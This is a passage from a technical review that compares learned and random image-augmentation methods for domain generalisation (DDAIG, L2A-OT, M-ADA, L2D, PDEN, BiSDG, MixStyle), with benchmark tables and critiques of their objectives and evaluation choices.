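*Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization* states the aim as making new domains unlike any source, but the formula compares each generated batch only with the source it came from. Suppose G turned MNIST digits into house numbers and vice versa. Each batch would be far from its source and from the other batch, so novelty and diversity would be high even though G had created no new domain. The objective has much the same loophole as DDAIG's, though an experiment described below suggests that the trained generator did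 not swap domains this way.

### Measuring the distance between two batches

The distance d builds on optimal transport, which is expensive to compute exactly. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, made it much cheaper by smoothing the transport plan. An exact plan for two batches of equal size pairs each image with one partner. A smoothed plan spreads each image over several partners, so the pairing of two images with two others might be 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. A computer can find such a plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix, which Cuturi found to be several orders of magnitude faster than standard methods. For batches A and B the distance is

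W(A, B) = min over M of Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ,

where Mᵢⱼ is the share of image i matched with image j, Cᵢⱼ is the cost of that match, and M must be sufficiently spread out.

Genevay, Peyré and Cuturi (2017), in *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences*, used this distance to train image generators. Small batches cause a difficulty, however, because two random batches from the same domain are never identical and so have a positive distance. L2A-OT takes its correction from Salimans, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving GANs Using Optimal Transport*:

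d(P, Q) = 2·E[W(X, Y)] − E[W(X, X′)] − E[W(Y, Y′)].

X and X′ are independent batches from P, and Y and Y′ are independent batches from Q. If two batches from one domain typically differ by 0.1, the corrected distance from that domain to itself is 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. If batches from two such domains differ by 0.4, the corrected distance between them is 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6.

Salimans and colleagues minimised this distance to make generated images match real ones. L2A-OT maximises it, which reverses the effect of the last term, −E[W(Y, Y′)]. Minimising this term encourages variety among the generated images, while maximising it rewards the generator for making batches within a new domain more alike. *Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization* attributes the tight clusters of new domains in its plots to the diversity term, but this reversal may also contribute. A classifier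 probably learns more from varied domains than from compact ones, although compact domains are easy to tell apart.

When L2A-OT matches two images, it measures their difference as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. This is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. The features come from a network that was trained to recognise the source domains and stays fixed while the generator trains. Salimans and colleagues kept updating their feature network so that the generator could not exploit differences the network missed. L2A-OT's fixed network has the opposite weakness, because the generator can learn to add small patterns that change the features greatly, as in an adversarial attack.

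*Multimodal Generation of Novel Action Appearances for Synthetic-to-Real Recognition* (2022) trains a generator with the same novelty and diversity terms, again measured by a frozen domain classifier, to help a model trained on computer-generated video recognise everyday activities in real video.

### Keeping the content

Distance alone would reward the generator for destroying the image, so L2A-OT adds two losses that protect its content. The cycle loss sends a generated image back through the generator with the code of its original domain, and penalises any difference from the original:

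‖G(G(X_k, k̃), k) − X_k‖₁.

The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute pixel differences. The generated image has to retain enough information to reconstruct the original.

A transformation can be reversible and still change the correct label, as when a 6 is turned upside down and becomes a 9. The classification loss addresses this by requiring a separate, pretrained classifier to assign the generated image to the original class. Because this classifier is not trained on the generated images, it cannot learn to identify the class from arbitrary signals added by the generator, as f could with signals from T in DDAIG.

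L2A-OT uses a classifier trained on the sources to decide which new images are acceptable. Its loss therefore discourages images that this classifier misreads, although the classifier would learn the most from them if their labels were still right. DDAIG's label classifier f keeps learning from altered images, so T can in principle move further from the sources as f improves. This gives DDAIG more room to explore than L2A-OT, but a weaker safeguard against images that no longer match their labels.

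The full objective is the sum of the two weighted content losses minus the novelty and diversity terms, which are multiplied by a weight. The task classifier trains alongside the generator and weights original and generated images equally.

### Accuracy on the benchmarks

The table gives average accuracy in per cent on domains held out of training, as the two papers report it.

| Benchmark | Plain training | CrossGrad | DDAIG | L2A-OT |
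|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits-DG | 73.7 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 78.1 |
| PACS | 79.5 | 80.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 |
| Office-Home | 64.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Both generators beat CrossGrad on every benchmark, by 1.1 to 2.4 points. They differ from each other by at most half a point, which is too little to rank them.

Most of the improvement came on difficult targets, while accuracy on PACS photos hardly changed. On SVHN, plain training reached 61.7%, CrossGrad reached 65.3%, and DDAIG and L2A-OT each reached 68.6%. On PACS paintings, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 84.2% with DDAIG and 83.3% with L2A-OT. On sketches, it rose from 69.2% to 74.7% with DDAIG and 73.6% with L2A-OT, so DDAIG still misclassified about a quarter of them.

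The pattern was different on Office-Home. DDAIG gained 2.9 points on Clipart and no more than 0.3 on any other domain. L2A-OT gained only 0.7 on Clipart, but 1.7 on Art and 0.8 on Real-World. Zhou and colleagues attribute DDAIG's result to the larger gap between Clipart and the other domains. L2A-OT's result doesn't fit that explanation well, so DDAIG's gain on Clipart may depend more on the method than on the domain.

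The comparisons on PACS are not fully controlled. The two papers report identical figures for plain training, which suggests that the L2A-OT paper copied them from the DDAIG paper. But the L2A-OT classifier trained for 40 passes through the data, compared with 25 for DDAIG, and at a slightly higher learning rate, so some of its gain could come from the training schedule. Outside evidence was also slow to appear. *Learning Gradient-based Mixup with Extrapolation toward Flatter Minima for Domain Generalization* (2022) had to rerun L2A-OT because it had no existing results on DomainBed, a common test suite for comparing such methods under the same conditions.

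Generators also add to memory use and training time. *Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (2021) describes L2A-OT as needing much more of both than its own method, which alters features inside the classifier. The version of MixStyle that doesn't use domain labels matched L2A-OT's 82.8% accuracy on PACS.

### The choice of λ

DDAIG's average accuracy of 77.6% on Digits-DG is higher than any single setting of λ achieved in the paper's sensitivity test, which reports accuracy in per cent for each held-out domain.

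| λ | MNIST | MNIST-M | SVHN | SYN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.3 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 79.8 | 76.8 |
| 0.3 | 96.4 | 61.9 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 76.8 |
| 0.5 | 96.6 | 61.2 | 68.0 | 80.5 | 76.6 |
| 0.7 | 96.4 | 64.1 | 65.9 | 80.8 | 76.8 |

The headline result combines the best values from four columns: 96.6 at λ = 0.5, 64.1 at λ = 0.7, 68.6 at λ = 0.1 and 81.0 at λ = 0.3. Zhou and colleagues give the typical range of λ but do not say how they chose it for each target.

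They set aside a fifth of the source images for validation, so they may have chosen λ by accuracy on those. If their choice were unrelated to accuracy on the target, the chance of picking the best of four settings all four times would be 1 in 256. Source accuracy could be a good guide to λ, which would make this outcome more likely, or the test results could have influenced the choice. Zhou and colleagues warn in their later survey that choosing a model with data from the test domain can make results too optimistic.

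With one λ for all targets, DDAIG's gain over plain training would be about 3 points instead of 3.9, and its advantage over CrossGrad would shrink from 1.8 points to 1.0 or less. It would still beat plain training, since every setting did so on every domain. However, the largest changes worked best on MNIST-M and the smallest on SVHN, and a developer has no obvious way to tell from the source data which kind of target to expect.

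*Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization* describes its settings more clearly than the DDAIG paper. It chose the weights of L2A-OT's losses from only six combinations, using accuracy on source validation data. L2A-OT's 78.1% on Digits-DG is therefore somewhat more trustworthy than DDAIG's 77.6%. The DDAIG paper gives no similar breakdown for PACS or Office-Home.

### Recognising people on new cameras

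Both papers include a test on a natural shift, using person re-identification. In this task, a system has to find images of the same person taken by different cameras. The researchers treated each camera as a domain, trained on one of two collections and tested on the other without adjustment. The collections are Market1501, which has 32,668 images of 1,501 people from six cameras, and Duke, which has 36,411 images of 1,812 people from eight. The people in the test collection are all new to the network, so it compares images by the distance between their features instead of classifying them.

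The table gives rank-1 accuracy, the percentage of searches in which the top result is the right person, followed by mean average precision, which also reflects how highly the other correct images rank.

| Method | Market1501 to Duke | Duke to Market1501 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 48.5 / 26.7 | 57.7 / 26.1 |
| CrossGrad | 48.5 / 27.1 | 56.7 / 26.3 |
| DDAIG | 50.6 / 28.6 | 60.9 / 29.0 |
| L2A-OT | 50.1 / 29.2 | 63.8 / 30.2 |

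CrossGrad brought almost no benefit, whereas both generators improved all four scores. L2A-OT's gain of 6.1 points in rank-1 accuracy from Duke to Market1501 is one of the largest in either paper. Person re-identification suits the methods well because cameras differ in colour and lighting, and the generators can change both. Even so, the best system put the wrong person first in more than a third of searches on Market1501 and about half of those on Duke.

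The DDAIG paper lists its network as OSNet and the L2A-OT paper lists OSNet-IBN, a variant with different normalisation, yet both report identical scores for plain training and CrossGrad. Perhaps the DDAIG paper also used OSNet-IBN but shortened the name. If not, some of L2A-OT's advantage could come from the network.

*Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization* also compares L2A-OT with three adaptation methods that use unlabelled images from the target collection. L2A-OT scored higher in every comparison except one with the method HHL, which had a mean average precision of 31.4 from Duke to Market1501. L2A-OT's newer network probably accounts for much of the difference, since plain training already beat all three adaptation methods on rank-1 accuracy from Market1501 to Duke.

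### What produces the gain?

Each paper removed parts of its method to find out which ones mattered. The results below are average accuracies on Digits-DG in per cent.

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Originals only | 73.7 |
| DDAIG images only | 72.9 |
| Originals and DDAIG images | 77.6 |
| Originals and StarGAN translations between sources | 73.8 |
| Originals and L2A-OT images, without content losses | 73.9 |
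| Originals and L2A-OT images | 78.1 |

DDAIG's images could not replace the originals. Training on them alone lowered accuracy on SVHN from 61.7% to 57.9%, though it raised accuracy on SYN by 1.3 points. But average accuracy was still 72.9% on real digits that T had not altered. A classifier that had learned only arbitrary patterns T added to mark each class would have failed on those digits, so most of the altered images must still have been usable examples of their class.

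The StarGAN result helps to rule out a simple explanation. Synthetic images greatly enlarge the training set, and extra images alone might have improved the classifier. Translating images between the existing sources also adds images, yet it gained only 0.1 points. It also suggests that L2A-OT did more than swap the sources around, which its formula would have allowed. The two generators have different training objectives, however, so poor translations could be another reason why StarGAN failed to help. The diversity term accounts for about 1 point of L2A-OT's advantage over StarGAN and presumably novelty for the remaining 3.3. (The paper's sentence on this credits both shares to diversity, evidently by mistake.)

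Without the cycle and classification losses, the generated images lost their content completely, and the gain nearly disappeared. Surprisingly, accuracy did not fall below that of plain training, even though half of the classifier's loss came from images with meaningless labels. The classifier may have learned to treat these images separately from real digits. Subtler errors, such as a 7 that has become a convincing 1, could be more harmful because they look like real digits.

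Another experiment compares synthetic domains with real ones. It keeps the number of training images constant and measures accuracy on MNIST-M, again in per cent.

| Sources | Plain training | L2A-OT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and SVHN | 54.6 | 60.9 |
| MNIST and SYN | 59.1 | 62.1 |
| SVHN and SYN | 45.2 | 49.7 |
| All three | 57.1 | 62.5 |

Averaged over the three pairs, plain training scored 53.0% and L2A-OT 57.6%. Adding the third real source to plain training gave 57.1%, so in this test the synthetic domains helped about as much as one more real source. L2A-OT gained a further 4.9 points from the third source, so neither synthetic nor real diversity replaced the other. The choice of sources mattered more than adding synthetic domains or a third source. Pairs that included MNIST did far better, probably because MNIST-M reuses its digits. Generating more new domains made little difference.

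### How new do the new domains look?

The generated digits mostly have different background patterns and stroke colours, and the generated PACS images differ mainly in colour and contrast. *Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization* acknowledges that the new domains do not look drastically different from each other, but justifies them by their distance in a network's feature space.

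The accuracy results support the generators more strongly than the feature distances do. Both generators improved accuracy on unseen domains more than CrossGrad did, and the comparison with StarGAN suggests that the novelty of the synthesised domains contributed to this. The evidence does not show that either network creates a new style comparable to cartoons or pencil drawings.

L2A-OT's own losses probably limit the new styles it can produce. Turning a photo into a pencil sketch removes its colours, and the cycle loss requires the generator to recover them. A change of contrast or a new tint is easy to reverse, so it adds much less to the loss. The cycle loss therefore protects the content but also discourages any change of style that discards information. It has a weight of 10 or 20, against 0.5 to 2 for novelty and diversity, although the raw losses are on different scales, so the weights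 are not directly comparable. DDAIG has no cycle loss, but it can only add a limited amount to each pixel, which makes a detailed background hard to erase.

Yet both methods improved accuracy on sketches by more than four points without generating images that look like sketches. The most likely explanation is that the classifier comes to rely less on colour and texture and more on outline, which is similar to the explanation for adversarially trained networks and artworks. If so, a synthetic domain has to vary the cues that will be unreliable in the target domain, and the generator can find those cues only if they affect the networks that guide it.

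Later methods changed the training objective or the generator itself. *Learning to Augment via Implicit Differentiation for Domain Generalization* (2022) trains its image transformations directly to improve the classifier's performance under simulated domain shift, instead of rewarding distance from the sources. It reports a gain of 4.6 points over plain training on PACS and argues that this objective works better than the more complicated ones in DDAIG and L2A-OT. *When Domain Generalization meets Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) uses a pretrained diffusion model instead of training a generator on the sources. The model edits images according to written instructions, and a chatbot suggests conditions such as snow or night-time, so the new domains can include things that no source image contains.

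## Can new domains be made from a single source?

DDAIG and L2A-OT learn what a domain is by comparing several sources. If all the training images come from one hospital, there is nothing to compare, and a domain classifier with a single category would give the same answer for every image. Researchers have instead tried to define what counts as outside the source using an autoencoder's errors, the features of the classifier being trained, or lists of ordinary image edits.

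Most of the methods below reuse Volpi and colleagues' 2018 test, in which a network trained on MNIST must classify digits from four other datasets.

### M-ADA: close in features, far in pixels

Volpi and colleagues penalise altered images for moving away from their originals in the network's features. Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, argue that this penalty also keeps the images too close to the source domain. Their method, M-ADA, keeps the penalty but adds a reward for leaving the source in pixel space. It alters each image by gradient ascent on

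L_task(x⁺, y) − α · ½‖z⁺ − z‖² + β · ‖x⁺ − V(x⁺)‖²,

where x⁺ is the altered image, z and z⁺ are the features before and after, and α and β are weights. V is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. For digits, it squeezes 3,072 pixel values through a bottleneck of 20 numbers. Having trained only on source images, V should reconstruct a white digit on black quite well and a digit on a patterned background badly. Its error therefore serves as a measure of how unlike the source an image is.

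In the theory behind the method, the classifier trains against the worst distribution P in a region with two radii:

sup { E_P[ℓ] : W_feature(P, P₀) ≤ ρ and W_pixel(P, P₀) ≥ η }.

Both W terms are optimal transport distances from the source P₀. The new domain must stay within ρ of the source in feature space, to preserve the label, and at least η away in pixel space, to differ from the source. As in the original method, fixed penalties (here α and β) replace the radii in practice.

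The autoencoder's reconstruction error is also only a proxy for W_pixel. The theory uses the distance between an altered image and its original, while the loss uses the distance between the altered image and its reconstruction. These agree only if V turns the altered image back into the original. V fails on static just as it fails on a new background. Where a small change in the image doesn't affect V's output, the gradient pushes each pixel further from its reconstructed value, which doesn't favour a coherent style. For example, if a pixel is 0.8 and V outputs 0.7, the pixel gets brighter.

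M-ADA also changes how the classifier learns from the new images. It creates the fictitious domains S₁, S₂ and so on one after another, and retrains V on each. The classifier then takes a trial step on the source S alone, with step size a:

θ̂ = θ − a∇L(θ; S).

It tests the trial parameters θ̂ on the fictitious domains, and finally updates the original parameters θ to lower

L(θ; S) + Σ_k L(θ̂; S_k).

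This is a form of meta-learning, because training rehearses the jump from a known domain to unknown ones. For a small step,

L(θ̂; S_k) ≈ L(θ; S_k) − a · ∇L(θ; S) · ∇L(θ; S_k),

so the update favours parameters for which a step that helps on the source also helps on the fictitious domains. The digit experiments used a learning rate of 0.0001, which probably makes that last term small and the procedure close to ordinary training on all the domains together.

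On the four unseen digit collections, M-ADA averaged 59.5%, compared with 54.6% for Volpi and colleagues' method and 49.3% for plain training. It also beat an ensemble built with the older method, which scored 55.8% and had seven times as many parameters. Removing the autoencoder term cut M-ADA's average to 55.4%. Removing the feature penalty cut it only to 58.7%, and removing meta-learning to 58.6%. Most of the improvement over the older method therefore came from pushing images outwards. The optimal transport distance from the source more than doubled with the autoencoder term, from 0.032 to 0.078. (The paper calls this an improvement of 58.9%, having divided by the larger number.)

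Accuracy peaked at three fictitious domains and then fell, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to an excess of adversarial images. They chose the number of domains and β by "the best classification accuracy" without saying on which data. If they used the target digits, the reported accuracy is somewhat inflated.

The gains over the older method were smaller on street scenes. The score rose from 19.7% to 22.3% when the training images showed a highway at dawn, and by about half a point when they showed fog or spring.

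The results on CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially damaged photos, suggest that M-ADA's images still behave like pixel noise. M-ADA's average accuracy at the highest severity was 65.6%, compared with 58.3% for the older method and 56.1% for plain training. But *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (Peng, Qiao and Zhao, 2021) shows that accuracy rose from 29.0% to 56.9% on Gaussian noise, while it fell from 36.9% to 29.7% under changes of contrast. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern for ordinary noise and for adversarial training.

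Peng and colleagues extend M-ADA by dropping the autoencoder and perturbing the network's internal features instead. A small auxiliary network learns the mean and spread of Gaussian noise to add at each layer, and sometimes softens the labels too. Average accuracy on digits rose to 61.3%, with a quarter fewer parameters and about 30% less training time. Nearly all of the gain came from SYN (49.0% to 57.1%), while accuracy on MNIST-M and USPS fell slightly. Because this version no longer makes images, a person can't inspect its output for wrong labels.

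Qiao and colleagues also fine-tuned an M-ADA classifier, trained on MNIST, on seven labelled images of each digit from SVHN, 70 in total. Accuracy on SVHN rose from 36.6% to 56.3%. This is adaptation rather than generalisation, but a developer who can get 70 labelled images from the target domain will gain more from them than from the images M-ADA synthesises.

### Generators that work against the classifier

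*Learning to Diversify for Single Domain Generalization* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) introduces L2D, which passes each image through several small branches and mixes the results. Each branch filters the image with random weights that change at each training step. It then shifts the mean and spread of the filtered values by learned amounts, which are its only trained parameters, and turns the result back into an image.

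They learn by minimising an estimate of the mutual information between the original features zᵢ and the altered features zᵢ⁺, which is the amount that one reveals about the other:

(1/N) Σᵢ [ log q(zᵢ⁺ | zᵢ) − (1/N) Σⱼ log q(zⱼ⁺ | zᵢ) ].

Here q is a network that predicts an image's altered features from its original ones. The estimate is high when q's prediction matches the image's own altered features much better than those of the other images in the batch.

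This definition of "outside" has two weaknesses. First, both versions of an image should show the same class, which limits how low their mutual information can go. If both show which of ten equally common digits the image is, they share at least ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, and a generator could go lower only by making some images stop showing the correct digit. Second, mutual information doesn't measure distance. Giving every image the same green tint could create a new domain, but the mutual information would stay high because each original would still perfectly predict its tinted version.

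To protect the label, L2D penalises any difference between the average features of a class before and after the change. Because the penalty compares only averages, the features of a single 7 can change as long as the average for all 7s stays the same. The classifier learns from both versions of each image, and an extra loss pulls its features for images of the same class closer together.

PDEN, introduced by Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Progressive Domain Expansion Network for Single Domain Generalization*, instead asks whether the classifier can still match an altered image with its original. Its score for the match is

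p = exp(z · z⁺) / Σⱼ exp(z · zⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other images in the batch, including the altered version. The classifier learns to raise p and the generator to lower it. Simply reversing the classifier's loss, −log p, would make training unstable, because its gradient with respect to p has size 1/p, which is 100 when p is 0.01. PDEN's generator therefore minimises −log(1 − p), whose gradient at that point is only about 1.

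By this definition, an image is outside when the classifier has not yet learned to ignore the change made to it. Once the classifier has learned to, PDEN trains a new generator to make a different change, and it repeats this 20 times for digits. The generator is an autoencoder whose style settings depend on random noise, and it is also rewarded for producing different images from different noise. A spatial transformer can replace the autoencoder if the designers want geometric changes.

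Turning a 7 into a 1 would also spoil the match, so PDEN needs a way to preserve the label. It requires the classifier to predict the right class and a second network to restore the original image. Because the classifier trains together with the generator, the generator could learn to add an arbitrary mark for each class and the classifier could learn to recognise it, as in DDAIG. The restoring network makes it harder to erase the digit, but it could also learn to read hidden marks. In PDEN's tests, accuracy on the three harder collections rose as the restoration loss was given more weight, and it levelled off instead of falling as the number of domains grew. This suggests that PDEN's images kept their labels better than M-ADA's.

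The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on MNIST.

| Test domain | Plain training | Volpi and colleagues | M-ADA | L2D | PDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 27.8 | 35.5 | 42.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 |
| MNIST-M | 52.7 | 60.4 | 67.9 | 87.3 | 82.2 |
| SYN | 39.7 | 45.3 | 49.0 | 63.7 | 69.4 |
| USPS | 76.9 | 77.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 85.3 |
| Average | 49.3 | 54.6 | 59.5 | 74.5 | 74.8 |

Both generators gained about 25 points over plain training, two and a half times M-ADA's gain. They also improved accuracy on USPS by seven or eight points. These results suggest that the losses on USPS came from the kind of image Volpi and colleagues' method generates, rather than from the trade-off they had conjectured between distant and near domains.

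On PACS, Wang and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older network, on photos alone. L2D raised average accuracy on the other three domains from 46.4% to 55.2%, compared with 50.9% for Volpi and colleagues' pixel-level method. Accuracy rose most on sketches, from 42.0% to 58.4%. On paintings, the pixel-level method did better than L2D, at 58.7% against 56.3%.

The learned shifts contributed relatively little to L2D's gain over plain training. Without them, when only the random filters made new images, L2D still scored 53.5%, keeping 81% of the gain. Some of that 81% comes from the loss that groups images by class, since removing this loss alone lowered the full method's score to 51.1%. The next section considers whether a generator needs to learn anything beyond random changes of style.

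The PDEN paper has no test on PACS, but *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists results for both generators with a newer network, ResNet-18. Averaged over all four choices of source, plain training scored 57.8%, Volpi and colleagues' pixel method 61.1%, L2D 65.3% and PDEN 65.7%. The generators' lead over the pixel method is much smaller here than on digits. With photos as the only source, L2D beat the pixel method by less than a point (53.2% against 52.4%), while PDEN reached 58.5%.

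PDEN also compares M-ADA with RandAugment, which applies ordinary edits chosen at random from a fixed list. RandAugment averaged 66.4% on the digits, seven points higher than M-ADA, even though it isn't based on a theory of worst-case distributions.

### Searching over edits instead of pixels

Changing an image's brightness alters all its pixels in a consistent way, which gradient steps on separate pixels seldom do. In *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, Volpi and Murino (2019) therefore restrict the adversary to edits of this kind. It can choose from ten types, including contrast, sharpness, single colour channels and solarising (inverting the brighter pixels), with 211 settings in total. The adversary applies the same chain of three edits to every image in the set, so each chain defines a synthetic domain, and there are 211³, or about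 9.4 million, possible chains.

The search needs no gradients. One version tries 10,000 random chains of edits and keeps the one that harms the classifier's performance most. The other is an evolutionary search that needs only 1,000 trials. It starts with ten chains, favours the harmful ones, splices pairs together and occasionally replaces an edit. During training, the algorithm repeatedly finds a chain that the current classifier handles badly and adds it to the augmentations.

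The table shows accuracy on MNIST in per cent. The searches ran separately against each classifier.

| Test images | Plain training | Volpi and colleagues' 2018 method | Random chains in training | Chains from random search | Chains from evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Worst chain, random search | 16.0 | 19.2 | 94.1 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
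| Worst chain, evolutionary search | 12.2 | 17.7 | 92.7 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| Colours inverted | 43.6 | 44.8 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 |

The 2018 method gave almost no protection against simple changes of colour and contrast, which is direct evidence that its images do not include such changes. Adding random edits to training closed most of the gap. In the second row, these edits account for 78 of the 82 points gained with random search, and the adversary accounts for the other four. But the test edits come from the same list as the training edits, so these scores don't carry over to a new domain.

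Nothing in the search ensures that an edited image keeps its label. Volpi and Murino acknowledge that a proper formulation would require that a perfect observer give every edited image the same label as the original. They rely instead on a list of mild edits, applied in short chains. This works for digits, whose labels do not depend on colour, but the same list could be harmful where colour helps to determine the label.

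Many real changes have no slider. No standard edit turns a clear road sign into one seen through falling snow. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, replace the list with a "model of natural variation" G(x, δ), which redraws image x under conditions set by δ, such as the amount of snow. Training then minimises

E[ max over δ of ℓ(G(x, δ), y) ].

Ordinary adversarial training uses x + δ instead of G(x, δ). Designers can write G by hand for rotation or background colour, but for weather they train an image-translation network on unlabelled pictures with and without the weather effect.

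Where such a G was available, Robey and colleagues report gains of up to 30 points over baseline methods on parts of ImageNet-C, including snow, frost, contrast and brightness. They also combined models, for instance to handle two changes at once.

The method requires existing pictures of the variation. If those pictures come from the target domain, it amounts to domain adaptation, and Robey and colleagues compare it with adaptation methods in one experiment. A model of the variation learned on one dataset can sometimes work on another, so a developer could train a model of snow on any suitable collection. But the classifier is protected only against changes that someone thought of and photographed. A hospital can't collect examples of a scanner fault that nobody has seen yet. Whether an altered image keeps its correct label also depends on how well the translation network redraws the object.

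Later work by the same group again uses several source domains. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes transformation models trained on the source domains of PACS and of two datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of natural shifts. The models learn variation from differences among the sources, which a developer with only one source doesn't have.

### What the newest methods add

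AdvST, a more recent method, combines a list of standard edits with Volpi and colleagues' original objective. It still balances the loss against distance in features, but the adversary adjusts a few settings instead of thousands of pixel values.

Zhang and colleagues take AdvST's images as they are and change the optimiser. They treat training as a dynamical system and ask what would happen to a tiny disturbance δθ of the network's weights. Its average rate of growth is the Lyapunov exponent,

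LE = lim (1/t) · ln(‖δθ_t‖ / ‖δθ₀‖) as t → ∞.

A positive exponent means that disturbances grow and training is unstable, while a very negative one means that they die out quickly, which the paper associates with overfitting. The aim is to keep the exponent just below zero, at the "edge of chaos". For a single weight with learning rate r and a loss of constant curvature h, the exponent is ln|1 − rh|. It is −0.69 when rh is 0.5 and −0.11 when rh is 0.1, so a lower learning rate brings it closer to zero. Whenever the exponent rises by an amount ΔLE, the method multiplies the learning rate by exp(−b·ΔLE), where b is a constant. Otherwise it leaves the rate unchanged.

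The table gives average accuracy (%) on unseen domains and the share of the final gain over plain training that AdvST had already achieved.

| Benchmark | Plain training | AdvST | AdvST with Lyapunov rule | Share from AdvST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 57.8 | 67.1 | 69.5 | 79% |
| Office-Home | 43.6 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 83% |
| DomainNet | 23.8 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 79% |

So about four fifths of the gain comes from the edits and the search over their settings. The DomainNet results partly separate the two, because RandAugment's random edits reached 26.3% without any adversary, achieving 59% of the final gain.

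The rule matters more when images are scarce. With a tenth of the PACS training data, it raised accuracy from 49.3% to 58.7%. But the rule can only lower the learning rate, and the main comparison, with four standard optimisers, doesn't show whether an ordinary schedule of falling rates would do as well. Some of the smaller differences are also doubtful, because the paper lists Volpi and colleagues' method, with sketches as the source, at 43.7% in one table and 60.4% in another.

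Heidari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, drop the search over edits altogether. Their method, BiSDG, builds five surrogate domains from fixed groups of three edits. One group shifts colours, for example, and another rotates, moves and shears the image. An encoder looks at a batch of images from one domain and produces a scale and a shift for each feature, so the classifier can adjust to the style of that batch. Training has two nested levels:

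minimise over ω: L_out(ω, Θ*(ω)), where Θ*(ω) minimises L_in(Θ, ω).

The inner level trains the classifier Θ on source images and adds a penalty when small adversarial perturbations change its predictions. The outer level trains the encoder ω so that the resulting classifier does well on the surrogate domains. Solving the inner problem fully at every step would take too long, so BiSDG uses a single gradient step instead.

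On the digits, BiSDG averaged 82.7%, compared with 80.1% for AdvST, 68.5% for Volpi and Murino's random search and 66.4% for RandAugment. Random edits account for about half of the 33-point improvement on plain training. No version of BiSDG uses the edits alone, so the exact contribution of the two-level training is unknown. Removing the adversarial penalty lowered BiSDG's average by 3.5 points to 79.2%, slightly below AdvST, so pixel perturbations contribute to the best result on this benchmark even though they imitate a new domain poorly.

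BiSDG's lead is smaller on harder images. Trained on PACS photos, it scored 65.3% to AdvST's 64.1%, with scores varying by one to two points between runs on each target. On DomainNet it scored 28.3% to AdvST's 27.1%. The Lyapunov method did almost as well as BiSDG, scoring 65.1% when trained on PACS photos and 28.2% on DomainNet. The scores for older methods in the PACS comparison look too low. Heidari and colleagues report 37.8% for Volpi and colleagues' method with ResNet-18, but Zhang and colleagues report 52.4% with the same network, and the method reached 50.9% even with AlexNet.

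The comparison between BiSDG and AdvST may also be unfair because BiSDG's encoder needs a batch of images to estimate their style. At test time, these would presumably be unlabelled images from the target domain. If so, BiSDG adapts slightly to the target using information that AdvST does not have, although a hospital could easily supply such a batch.

The fixed edits also bring in outside information. BiSDG's list includes inverting colours, which plain MNIST classifiers handle badly and which is an obvious edit to try for house numbers, since they may be dark on light. Researchers have known the four test collections since at least 2018 and can choose edits to suit them, even if they never train on a target image. A developer facing an unfamiliar scanner has to guess which edits to include and cannot confirm the guess from a single source.

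## Is a learned generator better than random style changes?

L2D kept most of its gain on PACS without its learned style changes, so a generator may not need to learn which domains to create. Several methods that use less compute copy a style from another image or change it at random, without searching for a domain outside the sources.

### Borrowing another image's statistics

Each channel in the early layers of an image network responds to one kind of local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour, at every position. The overall strength of these responses depends largely on style, while their arrangement depends on content. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, use this to repaint one image in the style of another. Their method, AdaIN, replaces the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel of a content image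 x with those of a style image y:

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y).

Suppose a channel responds to brushstrokes, and its values at four positions in a photo are 1, 1, 3 and 3. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1. If the same channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in a painting, the photo's values become 6, 6, 14 and 14. All four values are now much higher, but the last two are still higher than the first two. A decoder network then turns the adjusted features back into a picture. Huang and Belongie trained their decoder on roughly 80,000 photos and 80,000 paintings, and it can apply styles outside its training set.

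A classifier doesn't need the finished picture, so MixStyle leaves out the decoder and changes the statistics inside the classifier during training. It pairs image x with another image x̃ from the batch and gives x the statistics

σ_mix = λσ(x) + (1 − λ)σ(x̃) and μ_mix = λμ(x) + (1 − λ)μ(x̃).

With λ = 0.9, mixing the photo and painting above would give a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 1.3, so the photo's values would become 1.5, 1.5, 4.1 and 4.1. MixStyle draws λ at random from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so most mixtures stay close to one of the two styles. In any one channel, the mixed mean lies between the two original means, so MixStyle can fill gaps between known styles but can't go far beyond them.

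Randomly mixing styles matched a trained generator. *Domain Generalization with MixStyle* reports 83.7% accuracy on PACS when each pair of mixed images comes from two different domains, compared with 82.8% for L2A-OT, which trains a generator. In person re-identification, MixStyle raised rank-1 accuracy by 2.8 points when training on Market1501 and testing on Duke, and by 6.0 points in the other direction. L2A-OT gained 1.6 and 6.1 points, though it started from a more accurate plain network.

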